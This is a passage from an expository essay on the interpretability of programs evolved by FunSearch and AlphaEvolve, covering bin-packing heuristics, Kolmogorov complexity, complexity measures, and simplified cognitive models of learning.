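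Someone who knows the reason can also predict when the rule will fail. Suppose bins hold 100 units, every item has size 10, and the thresholds are 1 and 21. After seven items, a bin has 30 units free. An eighth item would leave 20 units free, so the rule opens a new bin, although the first could hold ten items in total. The reason is a full explanation of the rule, and c14's code does not include such an explanation.

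### Performance on other kinds of items

A heuristic can beat best fit on the items it evolved for and do badly elsewhere. Sim and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University tested this by comparing five evolved heuristics with five designed by people. They used 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million units. Many of the datasets were meant for packing with all items known in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items to create an online problem.

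They first confirmed that the evolved heuristics do well on the distributions these heuristics were evolved for. With 5,000 Weibull items, for example, c14 had an excess of 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Over the full set of problems, however, best fit came first with an average excess of 5.85%, and c12 came second. c14 came last with 113.21%, so on average it used more than twice the minimum number of bins. It was the worst of the ten heuristics on every dataset, including one of Weibull items with different parameters.

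c12's second place seems to support the idea behind it, but its code suggests a less flattering reason. The thresholds 7 and 21 are fixed numbers of units. If a bin holds thousands of units, very few placements leave a gap that small. Nearly all bins with room then get a score of 0.99, and c12 takes the first. In other words, it turns into first fit, which works reasonably well on many kinds of problems. On a dataset with bins of 1,000 units, c12 had the same average excess as first fit and best fit. A reader could have predicted this from the code, but c14's code gives no comparable warning.

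Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the constants in the evolved heuristics with a standard tuning program. Over the full set of problems, this changed the average excess by less than 3% of its value, sometimes for the worse. They suggest that the heuristics are too specialised for any tuning to help. But they tuned the constants on the same distributions that the heuristics had evolved for. To test whether the heuristics can adapt to other items, they would have needed to tune the constants on those items, as Herrmann and Pallez did with their own rule.

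Another experiment separates generalization to new orders of items from generalization to new item sizes. For each of nine heuristics, the researchers created 100 problems that only it won, with item sizes between 20 and 100. They then tested each heuristic on the 800 problems that the others had won. c12 came within 1% of the winner on 20% of these problems and FunSearch's short heuristic on 28%, compared with 12% for best fit. c14 came within 10% of the winner on only 6%. The two OR heuristics therefore coped well with unusual orders of items, as long as the sizes came from the range they had evolved for.

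Specialisation is not necessarily a flaw. In *CHAMP*, an earlier study of automatically created packing rules, Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) argue that users often have items with particular characteristics and benefit from a rule made for them, especially if they can produce a new one with little effort when the items change. The same reasoning applies to evolved rules used in industry, such as Google's scheduling rule for its data centres. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed only that their heuristic generalises to other problem sizes, not to other distributions. But a user still needs to know when a specialised rule will stop working, which is easier to see with c12 than with c14.

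### The dispute over "mathematical discovery"

Herrmann and Pallez also object to the phrase "mathematical discoveries" in the title of the FunSearch paper. They say an interesting idea must show why a method works, make sense without the code and help people design new methods. A mathematical discovery must also be new and significant. They argue that the bin-packing results don't meet this standard.

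Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the two distributions as well studied, but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing with either of them. They think this is most likely because nobody considered the question important. If so, beating best fit on them is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that experts had worked on for years.

They say more broadly that they know of no earlier work on online packing with equally likely item sizes and a minimum size above zero. But Özcan and Parkes (2011) studied exactly this type of problem in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, for example with bins of 40 units and items from 10 to 20. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and randomly changes good solutions, to fill in a table with a score for every combination of item size and free space. The resulting tables already clearly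 beat first fit and best fit.

These tables also allow a fairer test of FunSearch's modest claim that code is easier to understand than a list of numbers. Özcan and Parkes describe their best tables as "spiky", complex, and unlike any simple formula. Such a table would need nearly 6,000 scores for the OR datasets, whereas c12 has eleven branches, so c12 clearly passes this test.

c14 is short too, and its individual steps are easy to read. When Herrmann and Pallez conclude that it isn't interpretable even by FunSearch's definition, they go too far. Their objection is much stronger by the standard of Kim and colleagues, which requires that users can predict a method's results. FunSearch never promised that for bin packing.

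They also judge the bin-packing results by a claim that the FunSearch paper makes mainly about its cap set results. The sentence they quote, about the first discoveries for established open problems using language models, follows the cap set results in the abstract. Bin packing comes afterwards as an example of how widely the method applies. However, the paper does call the bin-packing heuristics new, and its title doesn't distinguish them from the cap set results.

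They also argue that nobody seems to have used what the heuristics supposedly taught. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of these mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved heuristics. Researchers instead developed better systems for evolving new ones. This is only weak evidence that the code taught people little, because many of these researchers wanted to improve the search and could show progress by beating c14's score without understanding c14.

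Herrmann and Pallez's study is itself an example of people learning from evolved code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed a process in which FunSearch suggests a solution and researchers examine it, then use what they notice to find better ones. Herrmann and Pallez did this and acknowledge that their work seems to support the proposal. In slides from July 2025, which were milder than the later paper, they called the heuristics "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable and generalizable" and added that understanding them still takes human expertise.

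They also concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them find their rule. They describe this as an advantage but not as insight, since a score alone could have provided it. c12 gave them more than a score, because its code already had the form of the two-threshold rule. But they had seen both the scores and the code before they wrote their own rule, so their success can't show how much the code contributed. Testing that would require giving one group of scheduling experts only the item sizes and FunSearch's scores, giving another group the code as well, and comparing the rules they came up with.

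## The theory: why short programs should have structure

Case studies can show whether a particular evolved program taught people something. The FunSearch paper also gives a general reason to expect understandable results. A program much shorter than the object it builds must exploit some regularity in that object, and FunSearch favours short programs. A theorem supports the link between short programs and regularity, but none supports the step from regularity to understanding.

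### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because `print("0" * 1000000)` outputs it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself outputs it.

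The shortest program depends on the programming language. Write *K*_A(*x*) for the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs the string *x*. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that

```
| K_A(x) − K_B(x) |  ≤  c      for every string x
```

This is because an interpreter for B, a program that runs B programs, can be written in A. Attaching it to the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program for *x* that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped. Because *c* doesn't depend on *x*, the choice of language hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter more than anything else for short ones, since an interpreter may take many thousands of bits.

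### Why short descriptions are rare

There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits. If a program is more than *c* bits shorter than the *n*-bit string it outputs, it has fewer than *n* − *c* bits. The number of possible programs that short is at most

```
1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−c−1)  =  2^(n−c) − 1
```

Each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^*c* has a program more than *c* bits shorter than itself.

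Fewer than one string in 10^24 can be produced by a program more than 80 bits shorter than the string itself, and 80 bits is only ten characters of ordinary code. A string with a much shorter program is therefore extremely unusual, and the program uses whatever makes it unusual.

Conversely, if a property is easy to state and few strings have it, those strings have shorter descriptions. For example, a 1,000-bit palindrome reads the same in both directions, so its first 500 bits and a short rule are enough to specify it.

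This description has two parts, a rule and the details that the rule leaves open. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned the same idea into a method for choosing between hypotheses, called minimum description length. It picks the hypothesis with the smallest total of

```
length of the rule  +  length of the data, given the rule
```

A vague rule is short but leaves nearly everything to be listed separately, while a very detailed rule leaves little to list but is itself long. The rule is the part a reader might learn something from.

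### What the builders conclude from this

Romera-Paredes and colleagues hypothesise that most problems people care about are structured, so programs describe their solutions more concisely than other representations do. They write that FunSearch "in a loose sense" looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity. They call this preference a "Kolmogorov-compressed inductive bias", where an inductive bias is a method's tendency to favour some solutions over others. They believe this bias is key to handling very large problems and use it to explain why FunSearch kept finding symmetric admissible sets.

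The I(12, 7) set shows how much symmetry can shorten a description. The set has one vector for each of the 792 ways to choose seven of 12 positions, with a 1 or 2 in each chosen position, so specifying it takes 792 × 7 = 5,544 bits. If the 12 positions are divided into four triples and the set stays the same when any triple rotates, one vector determines all its rotations, and there are 40 groups of rotations. Within a group, each triple that isn't all zeros leaves one choice between two patterns, such as 001 and 002. That makes 136 choices in total, and another 14 bits specify which positions form the triples, so the symmetric set takes about 150 bits.

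Symmetric sets are also rare. Swapping 1 and 2 everywhere in one position turns any full admissible set into another, and combining these swaps gives 4,096 versions of each set. If one version is symmetric for a given choice of triples, only 16 are, and swapping all or none of the positions in each triple turns one into another. At most one set in 256 therefore has the symmetry, which is in line with the researchers' estimate, so all three of their full sets are unlikely to have had it by chance.

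Georgiev and colleagues make a similar argument about AlphaEvolve. Their example is the problem of joining 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a well-known construction from five pentagons P and five five-pointed stars Q:

```python
for a, b, c in product(range(5), repeat=3):
    join(P[a, c], Q[b, (a * b + c) % 5])
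for a, c in product(range(5), repeat=2):
    join(P[a, c], P[a, (c + 1) % 5])
    join(Q[a, c], Q[a, (c + 2) % 5])
```

A search that changes a graph one edge at a time can get stuck at any of many "ugly" graphs that no single change improves. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that these graphs might not correspond to any simple program, so a search over programs would tend to avoid them. They add that several natural programs may generate the same optimal object, which gives the search more ways to find it. The program it finds may therefore not be the clearest one.

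The counting bound supports part of this. There are 2^1225 graphs on 50 labelled points and fewer than 2^800 programs with under 100 characters, so hardly any graph has a program that short. But the code above has about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, while a table with one bit for each pair of points takes only 1,225 bits. So even this elegant graph is too small for readable code to compress, though the code is still valuable because it shows the pattern.

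### How much the FunSearch programs compress

None of the papers makes the following comparison. The figures are new arithmetic from the published programs and sets, in bits, with eight bits for each character of code and without comments or skeletons:

| Set | Plain list | Economical list | Economical list using the symmetry | Evolved function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(12, 7) | 15,100 | 5,500 | 150 | 6,400 |
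| 512-point cap set | 6,500 | 2,600 | – | 5,400 |
| A(24, 17) | 9,050,000 | 4,400,000 | 8,000 | 4,800 |

A plain list gives every entry of every vector, but a list can be shorter if it relies on what the reader already knows, for example that the order of the vectors doesn't matter.

The A(24, 17) set fits the theory best, since a function of about 600 characters replaces a list of nine million bits. But most of the reduction comes from the symmetry, which people noticed in an earlier program and wrote into the skeleton. The 237,984 vectors are the rotations of 736 combinations of patterns. Each combination takes about 11 bits to specify, which gives the 8,000 bits in the table. The evolved function reduces that total by less than half.

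In the I(12, 7) case, the function printed in the main paper takes more bits than an economical list of the set. But it helped people find a symmetry that compresses the set by a factor of more than 30 and is much shorter to describe than the function.

Each of the 512 vectors in the cap set has eight entries, and each entry can take three values, so a plain list takes 512 × 8 × log₂ 3 bits, or about 6,500. An unordered encoding, which records only which 512 of the 6,561 possible vectors are in the set, takes log₂ binomial(6561, 512) bits, or about 2,600. The published function has about 680 characters, or 5,400 bits, which makes it slightly shorter than the plain list but twice as long as the unordered encoding.

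A programmer can write the same function much more tersely:

```python
def f(v):
 z=v.count(0);a=v[1]==v[7];b=v[2]==v[6];s=8;k=0
 if z:s*=.5**(a+b)
 else:s=72*1.5**(a+b+(v[3]==v[5]))
 for e in v:
  if e:s+=1
  else:s*=4 if k==0 else .5 if k==z-1 else 8*.5**k;k+=1
 return s*1.5**(a+b)
```

This version takes about 1,700 bits, less than the economical list. An equally terse skeleton would add about 1,400 bits and cancel the advantage, although a program that unpacks the economical list would also need some space. Another programming language could easily reverse differences this small, so there is no good evidence that the evolved program compresses the cap set.

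The hand-written description in terms of reflections has about 1,200 characters without its comments, or 9,600 bits. That is longer than the evolved function and even the plain list. It needs no skeleton, which makes up for some of the difference, and the lists of positions account for about a third of its length. People still find it more explanatory. In the I(12, 7) case, too, the researchers learned more from the longer of the two functions.

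### What the count leaves out

The length of the evolved function leaves out the information in the skeleton. With the starting function, which returns 0 for every vector, the skeleton for I(12, 7) already builds 548 of the 792 vectors, and the symmetric skeleton for I(15, 10) builds 1,842 of 3,003. Every program also relies on Python and its libraries, where a short name such as `product` can stand for a long piece of code. This makes little difference for A(24, 17), because the skeleton is a few thousand characters long and the whole program is still hundreds of times shorter than the plain list.

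The skeleton and the function together are a short description of any set that FunSearch builds, good or bad. The set of 548 vectors has an even shorter program than the full set, so a short program is interesting only if the object it builds is also unusually good.

No search can reliably minimise Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it for every string. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But the second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it prints couldn't have that complexity. In practice, FunSearch measures program length in characters and uses it only to choose among programs with the same scores.

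A messy object can have a short program too. For example, a program might start from a random graph and change one edge at a time until no change improves the score. Its random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed. With the seed fixed, the program is a short, exact description of the final graph, however ugly. That graph and the pentagon construction therefore both have low Kolmogorov complexity, though a reader would certainly see a difference between them. The claim that ugly graphs have no simple program is too strong, unless "simple" excludes programs that run a search. AlphaEvolve's search mode uses programs of this kind.

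### Short rules with unpredictable results

Even without random numbers or a search, a very short program can behave in ways that nobody can foresee. Rule 30, a system that Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s, works on a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. Every cell changes at once according to one line of code:

```
new = left ^ (centre | right)
```

Here `|` gives 1 if at least one of the two values is 1, and `^` gives 1 if the two values differ. Starting from a single 1, marked X, the first five rows are

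```
.  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  X  X  X  .  .  .
.  .  X  X  .  .  X  .  .
.  X  X  .  X  X  X  X  .
X  X  .  .  X  .  .  .  X
```

The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and goes on to look like a series of coin tosses, although a program of a few lines can generate any number of its digits. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to basic questions about this column, such as whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run.

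A million bits of the column have very low Kolmogorov complexity, so by the counting bound they are extremely rare among strings of that length. Their regularity is that Rule 30 produces them. But knowing this doesn't help anyone predict the millionth bit without working through the rows, so a regularity that a computer can use may be of no use to a person.

Evolved programs can have the same problem. The cap set skeleton adds a vector only if it is compatible with the earlier ones, and the best Weibull packing rule makes each choice depend on all the previous placements. In both cases, a short rule is applied many times, and a reader can't see the result from the rule alone. The program for A(24, 17) takes about seven hours to run, and there is no known faster way to find out which vectors it will include.

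Fawzi and Romera Paredes leave out this difficulty in the public announcement. They write that FunSearch favours programs with low Kolmogorov complexity and that this makes its output easier for researchers to understand. Short programs take less time to read, but the theory doesn't imply that people can predict or explain what the programs do.

### The language model's own habits

The language model's tendency to write code that resembles human code is a separate bias, unrelated to length. The terse cap set function above computes the same scores as the published one in about a third of the space but is much harder to read. The published version uses names such as `el_count` and puts each step on its own line. A search that minimised length would remove both.

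Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention the two biases separately, and one of their experiments partly isolates them. They replaced the language model with random edits to the code, such as inserting an operation or changing a constant, and searched for the symmetric I(15, 10) set. Two of five runs with the usual model, Codey, found the full set of 3,003 vectors. The random edits always fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had designed the edits to be capable of reproducing some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations they had to add by hand.

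The random edits still did better than the researchers expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the selection process. The experiment shows that the language model helps the search find good programs, but not how much it contributes to readability, because nobody compared how easily people could read programs from the two methods.

It is also unclear which bias led to the symmetric I(12, 7) sets. Symmetric sets take fewer bits to specify, but programmers also tend to write loops that treat every position the same way, and a model that copies this habit will often produce symmetric functions. Researchers could test this by running the language model without the preference for shorter code and counting how many of the full sets are symmetric.

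### Is understanding a kind of compression?

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that understanding something means being able to describe it more briefly. Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. Chaitin treats a scientific theory as a program that computes the observations, and considers it worthwhile only if it is shorter than the observations.

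Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) gives a more psychological version. *Understanding as Compression* argues that people understand something when they have a compact representation of it that they can use to produce the information they need. The representation has to be useful to a human mind, so the terse cap set function may fail this test while the longer published version does better. Reflections partly pass, because someone who remembers the rule "at least two matches" can reconstruct a quarter of the cap set and see why certain lines can't occur.

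This qualification keeps examples such as Rule 30 from refuting the account, but it also weakens the case for using program length as a measure. If a representation counts only when people can use it, counting bits can't establish whether they understand, so someone has to test what they can do with it.

In *Algorithmic Randomness in Empirical Data*, James McAllister (2003) argues that real measurements contain so much noise that no theory can compress them, and that scientific laws instead describe patterns within the noise. Minimum description length partly answers this objection, because it describes the pattern with a rule and lists the rest separately. Mathematical constructions have no measurement noise, but the description of the 512-point cap set has a similar form. Reflections describe part of the set, and unexplained lists of positions describe much of the rest.

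Bin packing suggests a further objection, that understanding a heuristic takes more than describing it as briefly as possible. The rule that the best OR heuristic never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units is a compact description of how it packs. The reason is that no item is smaller than 20 units. Adding this reason makes the description longer without changing any placement, but it lets people choose thresholds for other item sizes.

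A defender of compression can answer that the reason does shorten the description of a larger set of cases. One sentence about the smallest item replaces a separate pair of thresholds for every range of sizes. This is close to Friedman's idea of having fewer independent facts. It is also why a program that must work for every size is a better candidate for an explanation than a program for a single object.

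The three conditions that define the three-dimensional Kakeya construction take roughly 900 bits to write down. For *p* = 5, a table saying which of the 125 points belong to the set is shorter, at 125 bits. But the table grows to 2,197 bits for *p* = 13 and more than a million for *p* = 101, while the rule stays the same length. Proving that the set contains a line in every direction takes a few more lines of algebra, and the same proof covers all of these primes.

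## Experiments that push the search toward short and simple code

The theory gives reasons to want short programs, but FunSearch does little to produce them. It favours shorter code only among programs with identical scores, so it never accepts a lower score for a simpler program. Other systems can make that trade. In one experiment, a system built on AlphaEvolve cut the complexity of its programs by about 90%, and most of them still predicted people's and animals' choices better than models written by experts did. However, code can score as simpler on common measures of complexity and still be harder to follow.

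### How FunSearch favours shorter programs

FunSearch sorts the programs on each island into clusters. All programs in a cluster have the same score on every input. To choose an example for a prompt, FunSearch first picks a cluster, favouring high scores, and then a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. In the published Python code, each program in the cluster gets the weight

```
exp( −(length − shortest) / longest )
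```

Here `shortest` and `longest` are the lengths, in characters, of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. The full formula also divides the exponent by a temperature, which is set to 1. The chance of drawing a program is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a cluster contains one program of 500 characters and one of 1,000. Their weights are 1 and about 0.61 (exp(−0.5)), so FunSearch draws the shorter one 62% of the time.

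The formula printed in the paper gives a different answer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues define length there as a negative number, so shorter programs have higher values. They then divide by the highest value, which is also negative, and this reverses the preference. For the same two programs, the exponents are −1 for the shorter and 0 for the longer, so FunSearch would draw the shorter one only 27% of the time. The pseudocode in the supplement has the same problem. This is probably a notation error, since the paper describes FunSearch as favouring shorter programs, and the Python code does favour them. But the published code is a simplified version of the system that produced the results, so it can't completely settle the question.

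Even with the correct sign, the preference for shorter programs is weak. The exponent is between 0 and −1, so the shortest program in a cluster is at most about 2.7 (*e*) times as likely to be drawn as the longest. Cutting a program from 550 characters to 500 gives it only a 52% chance of being drawn over the longer version. Scores matter far more. At the starting temperature in Romera-Paredes and colleagues' pseudocode, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, and this advantage grows as the temperature falls.

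The length rule also affects only the examples given to the language model, which can still write a longer program next. When FunSearch restarts an island from the best program of another, it breaks ties in favour of the older program, not the shorter one. The length rule probably matters less in bin packing than in the cap set problem, because two packing heuristics share a cluster only if they use the same number of bins on every test sequence.

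Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch without the skeleton, without evolution, with a single island, and with one example per prompt instead of two. They did not test it without the length rule, so their experiments don't show how much the rule shortens the programs, or whether it raises or lowers the scores.

### Trading score for simplicity

A search can put more pressure on complexity in several ways. Suppose it has found these four programs:

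| Program | Score | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 1,000 |
| B | 69.8 | 300 |
| C | 69.0 | 100 |
| D | 68.9 | 200 |

A comes first under FunSearch's rule, because no other program has the same score. A *complexity penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each unit of complexity. B comes first, with 69.5, if the penalty is 0.001 per unit, and C comes first if it is 0.01. The user therefore has to decide in advance how much score a simpler program is worth.

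Setting a *floor*, or minimum score, avoids this choice. The search then looks for the simplest program that reaches the floor. With a floor of 69.5, that program is B. The search can also treat score and complexity as separate objectives and keep every program that no other program dominates. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates D, so the search would drop D and keep A, B and C. These three form the *Pareto frontier*, and a person can look at them before deciding how much complexity to accept.

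FunSearch's second search for an I(12, 7) set did use a penalty, but it was only a millionth of a point per left-out vector. There are 3^12, or 531,441, vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s with 12 entries, so the total penalty could never outweigh one extra vector in the set. The penalty also ignored how complicated the function was.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, present MEoH, which searches for a frontier of heuristics that make different trade-offs between objectives. They criticize earlier systems for neglecting the complexity of heuristics and the readability of code, but their own experiments optimize only solution quality and running time. On Weibull bin packing and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of points), they report heuristics that run up to ten times faster than those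 of earlier methods, with solutions that are as good or better.

Running time is a poor measure of readability. A table of stored answers can run very fast without explaining anything, and a clear program may be slow. MEoH compares the structure of programs, but only to keep the population varied. A heuristic ranks lower if others dominate it, especially if their code is similar. This discourages near-copies, which may all be equally hard to read.

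Users can also ask for readable code in the prompt, as Georgiev and colleagues did for the thin triangles and the electric charges. Some of the resulting programs still used numerical optimisers. Results on the triangle problem were weaker, but it's unclear how much the request for readable code contributed, because the researchers also told the system to avoid black-box optimisation.

Restricting the building blocks is a more forceful approach. Older genetic programming systems build programs from a fixed list of operations that the user provides. The random edits that Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried in place of the language model also used a fixed list, with six operations that take two inputs, such as addition, and 15 that take one, such as the logarithm. Each edit added one operation and gave each existing operation a 10% chance of being deleted. If scores had no influence, programs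 would settle at around ten operations, because an edit to a program of that size deletes one operation on average.

Random edits did worse than the language model's edits, but the experiment changed both the available operations and the way edits were chosen, so the worse results can't be attributed to the restricted operations alone. A short list of operations also doesn't guarantee clarity. Rule 30 can be written with only two, yet its behavior is hard to understand.

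### What complexity measures count

All of these methods except restricted building blocks and a plain request in the prompt need a number for complexity. Four common measures are

- **characters**, the length of the text;
- **syntax-tree nodes**, the number of statements, operations, variables and constants in the program once a computer has parsed it;
- **cyclomatic complexity**, which for a simple function is the number of decisions, such as `if` statements, plus one;
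- **Halstead effort**, an estimate of how much work a programmer needs to understand the code.

Halstead effort depends on operators, such as `+`, and operands, such as variables and constants. If a program has *n*₁ different operators used *N*₁ times in total, and *n*₂ different operands used *N*₂ times in total, its effort is

```
(n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2) × (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
```

The effort rises when a program is longer, uses more kinds of operators or keeps reusing the same variables.

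The toy packing function with the 6 and the 11 shows how all four measures can go wrong. Here is its formula next to a plainer version:

```python
def short(gap):
    return -(6 * gap % 11)

def plain(gap):
    if gap % 2 == 0:
        return -gap
    return -gap - 10
```

With bins of 10 units, the two functions make exactly the same choices. `plain` gives even gaps scores from 0 down to −8 and odd gaps scores from −11 down to −19, so its order of preference is clear from the code, whereas a reader of `short` has to calculate it. Yet every measure rates `short` as simpler:

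| Measure, without the `def` line | `short` | `plain` |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, not counting spaces | 17 | 34 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 7 | 14 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Halstead effort | 23 | 99 |

(The Halstead figures count only arithmetic and comparison symbols as operators, and treat a minus sign in front of a number as different from subtraction.)

A search that minimised any of these measures would replace `plain` with `short`. FunSearch's two I(12, 7) programs are a real example of the same problem, since the researchers found the longer one more revealing.

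The measures also differ in what they ignore. FunSearch counts all the characters in a function's text, so a helpful comment or a descriptive variable name makes a program slightly less likely to appear in a prompt. The other three measures ignore comments and variable names. All four can count a call to a powerful optimiser as a small piece of code, even if the optimiser does nearly all the computation. None accounts for the effect of applying a simple rule thousands of times, and that repetition is why c14's packing is so hard to foresee.

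These are reasons to be careful with the numbers, but the numbers still have some use, because cutting a program from several hundred lines to one page usually removes a lot that a reader would otherwise have to check.

### Evolved models of learning

The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from research on how people and animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, a subject repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a reward that changes over time. A cognitive model is a hypothesis about what the subject remembers and how that affects the next choice. In this research, the program is the scientific result, so it matters whether people can understand it.

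In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write programs that model how three species make choices. The evolved programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models, and the researchers say people can readily interpret them as hypotheses. In an online thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), they describe a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but say they selected their final programs mostly for accuracy.

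A later project made simplicity an explicit goal. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, present DataDIVER, which uses AlphaEvolve in two stages and then rewrites the results:

1. AlphaEvolve looks for the program that best predicts the subjects' choices, however complicated it is.
2. Starting from the frontier of programs found in the first stage, AlphaEvolve looks for simpler ones. The prompt asks for simplification, and the evaluator rejects any program whose predictions fall below a floor. Among the rest, it favours low Halstead effort. Three separate runs use a high, a medium and a low floor.
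3. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites the simplified programs to make them more readable without changing what they do.

The third stage is needed because, as Kasenberg and colleagues point out, Halstead effort ignores documentation, organisation and consistency.

DataDIVER was applied to five datasets, one from humans, one from flies, one from monkeys and two from rats. It evolved programs on half the subjects in each dataset, and the programs were tested on the other half. Each dataset also had a strong model that experts had written by hand.

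The programs from the first stage predicted choices about as well as neural networks did. Kasenberg and colleagues believe that no readable-code model had done this before on such data. But on average the programs had almost 13 times the Halstead effort of the handwritten models. They had plenty of comments and familiar variable names, and were still so long and repetitive that the researchers found them hard to interpret. By contrast, the simplest programs fitted on a page:

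| Program | Halstead effort, compared with the first stage | How well the researchers could understand it |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 100% | too long and complex to interpret easily |
| High floor | 30% | often not fully |
| Medium floor | 14% | fully, with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 9.8% | readily |

The low-floor programs had on average only 59% of the effort of the handwritten models. (These are averages over programs of very different sizes, so multiplying one by another doesn't give a consistent result.)

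Simplification made the predictions worse, and lower floors led to larger losses on all five datasets. But 54 of the 58 evolved programs still predicted choices significantly better than the handwritten models. Kasenberg and colleagues measure fit by normalised likelihood, which is roughly the average probability that a model gives to the choice the subject made. The first-stage programs beat the handwritten models by 5.8 percentage points on the human data, 1.4 points on one of the rat datasets, and about half a point on the other three. Each of the 54 programs must have lost less than the first-stage program's lead on its dataset.

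So a large part of the complexity contributed very little to the predictions. The experiment can't show which part of the method removed it, because the floor, the prompt and the preference for low effort were all used together. The people who built the system also made the judgements in the last column of the table. They knew the field well, and they judged the programs after Gemini had rewritten them.

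The contrast with the earlier project suggests that explicit pressure toward short, simple code matters more as searches become stronger. Castro and colleagues selected mostly on accuracy and considered their programs interpretable. When many of the same researchers used AlphaEvolve to optimize for accuracy alone, they got better predictions but much less manageable code. The two projects differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

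### What the simplified models taught

The researchers learned something new from the human data, where people chose repeatedly between four options and received 1 to 100 points each time. Standard models assume that people adjust their estimate of an option's value gradually:

```
value = value + rate * (reward - value)
```

When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the evolved programs, the update for the chosen option looked like this familiar rule. They then tested automatically which parts of the programs could be removed or simplified, and found that the new reward could replace the old value, which is the same as setting `rate` to 1. This implies a different theory, in which people remember the last reward from an option and don't build up an average. Psychologists have been debating this point. The evolved code contained an unnecessary detail, so a person who trusted a first reading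 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

For options that were not chosen, the programs did change values gradually, moving each one toward a running average of recent rewards. Together, the two rules lead to the surprising prediction that a high reward two turns ago should make a person more likely to switch. Suppose someone chooses option A twice and gets 80 points, then 40. In a standard model, A's value is higher than it would be if the first reward had been 20. In the evolved model, A's value is 40 either way, but the 80 has raised the average toward which the other three options drift.

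Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they checked the human data. The data also confirmed a prediction about habits from two of the evolved programs. In those programs, the tendency to repeat an option could drop to zero as soon as the person chose something else once, even after a long run of the same choice.

These checks used the same dataset that had produced the programs, so they don't show that the patterns would appear in a new experiment. But they show that the programs pointed to specific, testable features of behaviour that the handwritten model had missed. This goes well beyond readability, because the researchers could work out from the rules how people should behave, including in ways they had not thought to look for.

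They got there by comparing programs from several runs and floors for each dataset, dropping any mechanism whose removal didn't affect the fit, and combining the most important remaining mechanisms by hand into what they call a synthesis program.

Giving up a little score for simplicity makes more sense when modeling how people learn than in some other problems. A model that predicts choices slightly less well may be a better theory, since some of the extra detail may matter little to how people learn. But a cap set with 495 points is of little use to someone trying to beat a record of 496, however elegant its program. In bin packing, simplicity may not require giving up any score. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule is easier to understand than c12 and c14 and still beat them, so FunSearch had not yet reached the point where a simpler heuristic had to score worse.

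## Studies of whether people understand evolved programs

Most people who have reported learning something from an evolved program had built the system, chosen the problem or run the search. There is much less evidence about everyone else. One study followed outside mathematicians as they used AlphaEvolve. Other researchers have tested how well people understand ordinary code or code that a language model wrote on request.

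### How mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve through a web interface for three months. They were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some were fluent in Python and others rarely wrote code. The mathematicians chose their own problems and created more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them after three to four weeks of use, logged their experiments, and analysed the messages they exchanged with AlphaEvolve's developers.

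A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, which is more code than anyone can read. Bäuerle and colleagues say that reviewing even one program of over 1,000 lines is an inefficient way to find out how a run is going. Users looked first at the chart of the best score over time, then relied most on the constructions and pictures of them. The interface's AI-written summaries of single programs were vague, but they helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

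Much of the time, the mathematicians studied what the programs produced, as they could have done with any other optimiser. The interface encourages this, because its set-up assistant steers users toward the problem formats that work best for AlphaEvolve. For kissing numbers, that format is a search within a time limit, and reading the code reveals little about the answer.

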